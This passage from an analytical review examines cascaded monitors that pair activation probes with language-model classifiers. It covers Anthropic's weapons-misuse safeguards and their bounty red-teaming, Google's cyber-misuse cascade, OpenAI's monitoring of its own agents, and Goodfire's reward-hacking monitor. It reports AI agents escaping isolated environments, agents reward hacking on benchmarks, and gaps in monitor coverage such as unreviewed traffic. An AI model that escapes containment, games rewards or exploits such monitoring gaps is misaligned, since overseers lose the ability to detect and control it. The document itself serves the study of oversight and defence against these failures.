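where c₁ is the cost of the probe and c₂ the cost of the language model. The probe is almost free, so with q at 5% the cascade costs about 5% as much as having the language model read everything. This assumes that the exchanges it reads are of average length.

The first detector can screen for topic instead of harm. Cunningham and colleagues point out that OpenAI's biology safeguards start with a fast classifier that checks only whether the content concerns biology. Topic is easier to classify than harm, but this filter also sends harmless content, such as biology students' homework, to the stage that uses more compute.

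### Checking 10,000 false alarms

In the earlier example of a million exchanges, 100 were harmful, and a low threshold gave 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Suppose a language model checks those alarms, and it normally flags 95% of harmful exchanges and 2% of harmless ones. If the two detectors err independently, about 86 true alarms (0.95 × 90) and about 200 false ones (0.02 × 10,000) remain.

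| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Exchanges the language model reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, low threshold | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 0 |
| Probe, high threshold | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% | 0 |
| Language model alone | 95 | 20,000 | 0.5% | 1,000,000 |
| Cascade | 86 | 200 | 30% | 10,090 |

The language model alone would find nine more harmful exchanges than the cascade, but it would cost about 100 times as much and raise 100 times as many false alarms.

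The assumption of independence matters much more for the false alarms than for the true ones. The probe misses 10 harmful exchanges and the language model would miss 5, so the cascade keeps between 85 and 90 true alarms, depending on how many of those 5 the probe also misses. But the language model would flag about 20,000 harmless exchanges, and these could include anywhere from none to all of the probe's 10,000 false alarms.

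Some overlap is likely, because the same harmless exchanges are hard for both detectors. A lecture about a past security breach, for example, uses the vocabulary of an attack, which can mislead a detector that reads activations as well as one that reads text. Karne's pairs of detectors suggest that the overlap can be large. In each pair, each detector flagged 1% of harmless prompts and the two together flagged 1.5–1.9%, so about 0.1–0.5% must have been flagged by both. With independent errors, that figure would have been only 0.01%. Each detector therefore repeated 10–50% of the other's false alarms. If the language model in the example repeated the same share of the first detector's false alarms, 1,000 to 5,000 would remain, and precision would be about 2–8% instead of 30%.

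Cunningham and colleagues compared how a probe and two text classifiers ranked attempts to get information about weapons. The probe's ranking was less similar to the small text classifier's than the two text classifiers' rankings were to each other. They take this as a sign that the probe makes more independent errors. The evidence is indirect, because two perfect detectors would also rank the attempts alike. The comparison also concerns attacks, while most alarms in live use come from harmless exchanges.

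Cunningham and colleagues' results from averaging scores are more convincing. With every detector set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the average of the probe and the small text classifier let through substantially fewer attacks than either one alone. Averaging the two text classifiers helped only modestly. They picked the best weights using the test data, but equal weights did nearly as well, so that choice can't explain much of the gain. They had also trained the probe to reproduce the scores of another text classifier, which should have made its mistakes more like a text classifier's.

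Probes can also be better than language models at particular tasks. Kramár and colleagues cite Youstra and colleagues (2025), who found that probes defended better against attacks written in cipher. A cascade that lets the language model dismiss any alarm would lose some of that advantage.

### Anthropic's weighted cascade

Anthropic's production system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model is answering. When the score passes a threshold, a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, reads the exchange. The final score combines both results:

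z = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In an invented example, the system refuses when z is above 0. If the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −4, z is −0.7 and the exchange passes. If the probe gives +6 and the classifier still gives −4, z is +1.5 and the system refuses. A very high probe score can therefore outweigh the classifier, so combining the scores partly serves as an upper threshold.

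From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment, scoring live traffic without changing what users received. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, so more than 99% of the escalated exchanges would have passed.

The 0.05% includes justified refusals as well as mistakes. Since almost all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. But a low refusal rate isn't evidence of high recall, because a system that never refused anything would have a rate of zero.

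The table compares the production system with three others that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The last-generation system has separate classifiers for the request and the answer. The exchange classifier reads the two together, and the two-stage cascade runs a smaller language model before the exchange classifier. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

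| System | Relative compute | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The production system needs about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but the exchange classifier is a compute-heavy baseline. The production system needs about 29 times less than the last-generation system. Part of the reduction comes from newer models and more efficient code. Before the researchers added any cascade, the updated second-stage classifier already used about a third as much compute as the original exchange classifier.

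The probe itself still saves a lot of compute. In the two-stage cascade, the small language model that read everything used about 77% of the compute. Replacing it with a probe removes nearly all of that, and sending on 5.5% of traffic instead of about 10% nearly halves the rest. Together, these changes give 27.8 × 0.23 × 0.55 = 3.5, which matches the table.

Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% they found for the last-generation system in their own comparison. They also contrast it with a rate of 0.38% for the earlier system, which makes the improvement look larger, but that figure comes from a 2025 paper by Sharma and colleagues. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade both refused less than the production system.

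The evidence on robustness comes from red-teamers who tried to break the system for a bounty. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. None of their attacks got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

The rate of one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is the lowest in the comparison, but one vulnerability is too few to establish a difference. If the production system were as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade, a test of this size would find one vulnerability or none about 48% of the time. Even at the last-generation system's rate, the chance would be about 12%. The systems also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and bounties between some of the tests.

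A bounty programme can also miss attacks that experts would find. Nobody in the programme found a universal attack on the two-stage cascade either, but expert red-teamers outside it did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The evidence suggests that the probe made the system much cheaper to run without an obvious loss of robustness.

Anthropic has since added a check that uses Claude itself instead of a probe or a separate model. After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). Claude has already processed the conversation, so the check adds only the instruction and a few tokens of output. At a false positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

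These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so misuse that both checks missed doesn't count against the result. Zhang, Xia and colleagues also report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, which is a better reason to add it than the agreement figures. However, a user who has talked the model into a harmful answer may also have affected its judgement of that answer, a risk that a separate classifier avoids.

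### Google's cascade for cyber misuse

Kramár and colleagues combined their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the prompt and decides whether it is an attack. They first sent Flash every prompt whose probe score fell within a band centred on the probe's normal threshold. They then let the band's upper and lower limits vary separately. They count a false alarm on ordinary traffic as much worse than a missed attack, so the best band may not be symmetrical.

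Sending about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or Flash alone. Sending more than the best share made the results worse, which supports trusting the probe when its score is extreme.

The confidence intervals on the cost curve are wide, and most of them overlap. Kramár and colleagues also chose the best points using the test data. They consider this harmless because they varied only one parameter, but it probably makes the best result look slightly better than it is. The apparent gain in accuracy over Flash is therefore uncertain, but the cost saving is much more certain because Flash processes so few prompts.

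They also write that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly one fiftieth of its cost. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, if the deferred prompts are of average length. One fiftieth would correspond to deferring about 2%, so it presumably comes from a cheaper point on the same curve. The share of prompts deferred will also differ in live use, because most of the test sets consist of attacks or security questions, which are rare in ordinary traffic.

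The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than Flash as the second check at every cost level. It raised fewer false alarms on most of the harmless test sets but missed more attacks, including 16% of the short ones compared with Flash's 9%. Developers should therefore test candidates for the second check instead of assuming the most capable model is best. Both models used the same fixed prompt, so Pro might beat Flash with a prompt written for it.

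*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a review of new research, concludes from the Anthropic and Google studies that combining probes with classifiers reduces cost and errors. Both studies support the claim about cost, but the evidence for fewer errors comes mainly from Anthropic's offline tests, because Google's error bars overlap.

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings "have informed the successful deployment" of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. This shows that Google considered probes good enough to use, but the accuracy figures for the cascade come from test sets, not from that deployment. The figures cover only cyber misuse, and only prompts, not Gemini's answers. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

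### Probes in OpenAI's internal monitoring

OpenAI instead uses probes to find misconduct by its own AI agents. In the system it described on 29 October 2026, activation probes are "Layer 0". Activity they flag goes to a language model, which reads the agent's recent conversation, its reasoning and its tool use. If this model finds something suspicious, an AI investigator examines the case in more detail.

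Diario TI reports that OpenAI tuned the probes to catch as many cases as possible and accepts false alarms in return. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag, because it is still assessing whether they detect unknown forms of misconduct.

The random sample gives OpenAI a chance to discover a kind of misconduct that the probes always miss. If it happens once, the chance that the reviewer receives it is 5%, so the sample would probably miss a single catastrophic case. The sample is better at finding common failures, because the chance that the reviewer receives at least one case rises to 51% (1 − 0.95¹⁴) after 14 independent cases and 95% after 59.

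The sample also provides an estimate of the probes' recall. Suppose the reviewer confirms 300 cases among the probes' alarms and 3 in the 5% sample. Scaling up those 3 gives about 60 missed cases in total, so recall would be about 300/360, or 83%. This estimate is very rough, since chance could easily have produced 1 or 5 cases in the sample. It also leaves out any misconduct that the reviewer fails to recognise.

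This protection adds a lot of work. If the probes flag 1% of traffic, the random sample is about five times as large as the set of alarms, so most of the work is in effect checking the probes. That is reasonable while OpenAI doesn't know what they miss.

Some of OpenAI's most important workloads skip the probes and go directly to the reviewer. These are reinforcement learning of its most advanced models and internal use of Codex, its coding agent, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The article attributes this to "the sensitivity of the probes", which could mean that the probes raise too many alarms on this traffic to save any work, or that OpenAI does not trust them to catch enough. Either way, OpenAI's system is not evidence that probes can safely screen these workloads.

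The response times OpenAI has published are for the whole system. When OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, the monitors alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment. In the real attack, more than 30 hours passed between the first escape and the breach of Hugging Face's systems. Diario TI notes that the replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction and has no published independent validation.

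In September, the monitors detected a real escape from a training run within 15 minutes. If training runs already skipped the probes at that time, the probes played no part in the alert. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring across most internal and external uses of its leading models, but this doesn't measure how much traffic its probes cover.

### What outsiders can check

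Only the companies can measure how often their monitors escalate or refuse live traffic, and how much computing this takes. Their reports are therefore the best available evidence that cascades with probes can run at this scale. These quantities are also easy to count, and the companies would be unlikely to miss a large error.

Recall on live traffic is much harder to measure, because someone has to find the harmful exchanges that the system missed. The cascade in the example misses 14 harmful exchanges in every million, so a reviewer would have to read about 70,000 unflagged exchanges to expect to find one of these. Red-teaming avoids this problem by supplying known attacks, but the result depends on the attackers' skill and how long they try.

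Companies also choose what to publish. According to Diario TI, OpenAI reported that some versions of its monitors caught significantly more cases than others, but gave no detection rates. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the better versions caught 95% of cases or 50%.

An outside test can find problems that a detection rate doesn't show. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. Even a perfect detector would have missed any misconduct in that traffic. The test covered the system before OpenAI expanded it, and OpenAI could remove information it considered confidential from the published summary.

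Monitors for open models are easier to test independently. In October 2026, Goodfire launched a monitor for Kimi K3 on Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Press accounts of the launch give different figures, so they are a poor guide to the monitor's accuracy. But anyone with enough hardware can run Kimi K3, unlike Claude or Gemini, so other researchers could look for the signal of reward hacking that Goodfire reported in September.

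A cascade would save less in this setting, because Goodfire found reward hacking in at least half of attempts on the benchmarks it studied. In the earlier example, where half of 1,000 attempts involved cheating, the probe would send 475 to the second check, so the cascade would cost nearly half as much as checking everything, compared with about 1% in the example where harm is rare.

### Cascades made only of probes

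The stronger check can also be a more elaborate probe. Kramár and colleagues describe a sequence of probes, developed by Oldfield and colleagues (2025), in which each stage adds terms to a polynomial and takes more computation. The monitor can stop after the early terms if the score is already clear.

The simplest version is a linear probe. The next one adds products of pairs of entries:

s₁ = b + ∑ wᵢhᵢ

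s₂ = s₁ + ∑ mᵢⱼhᵢhⱼ

Each product has its own trained weight, m. Products can detect combinations that a weighted sum can't. As a simplified example, suppose one entry is +1 when the model answers "Yes" and −1 when it answers "No", and another is +1 when the true answer is yes and −1 when it is no. The model's answer is false whenever the product of the two entries is −1. No weighted sum of the entries can separate false answers from true ones, because each entry is +1 as often as −1 in both groups.

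Using all the products takes much more computation than a linear probe. An activation with 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million different pairs, compared with 4,096 weights in the linear probe. A practical version has to limit the number of terms, and it makes sense to compute them only for unclear cases. Even the full set would need far less computation than a language model with billions of parameters.

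Such a cascade can run entirely on activations the monitored model has already computed, so the operator doesn't have to load a second model. But because its stages all use the same activations, their mistakes are probably more alike than those of a probe and a text classifier. If the activations don't distinguish a security lecture from an attack, extra terms won't help, but a language model that reads the text might.
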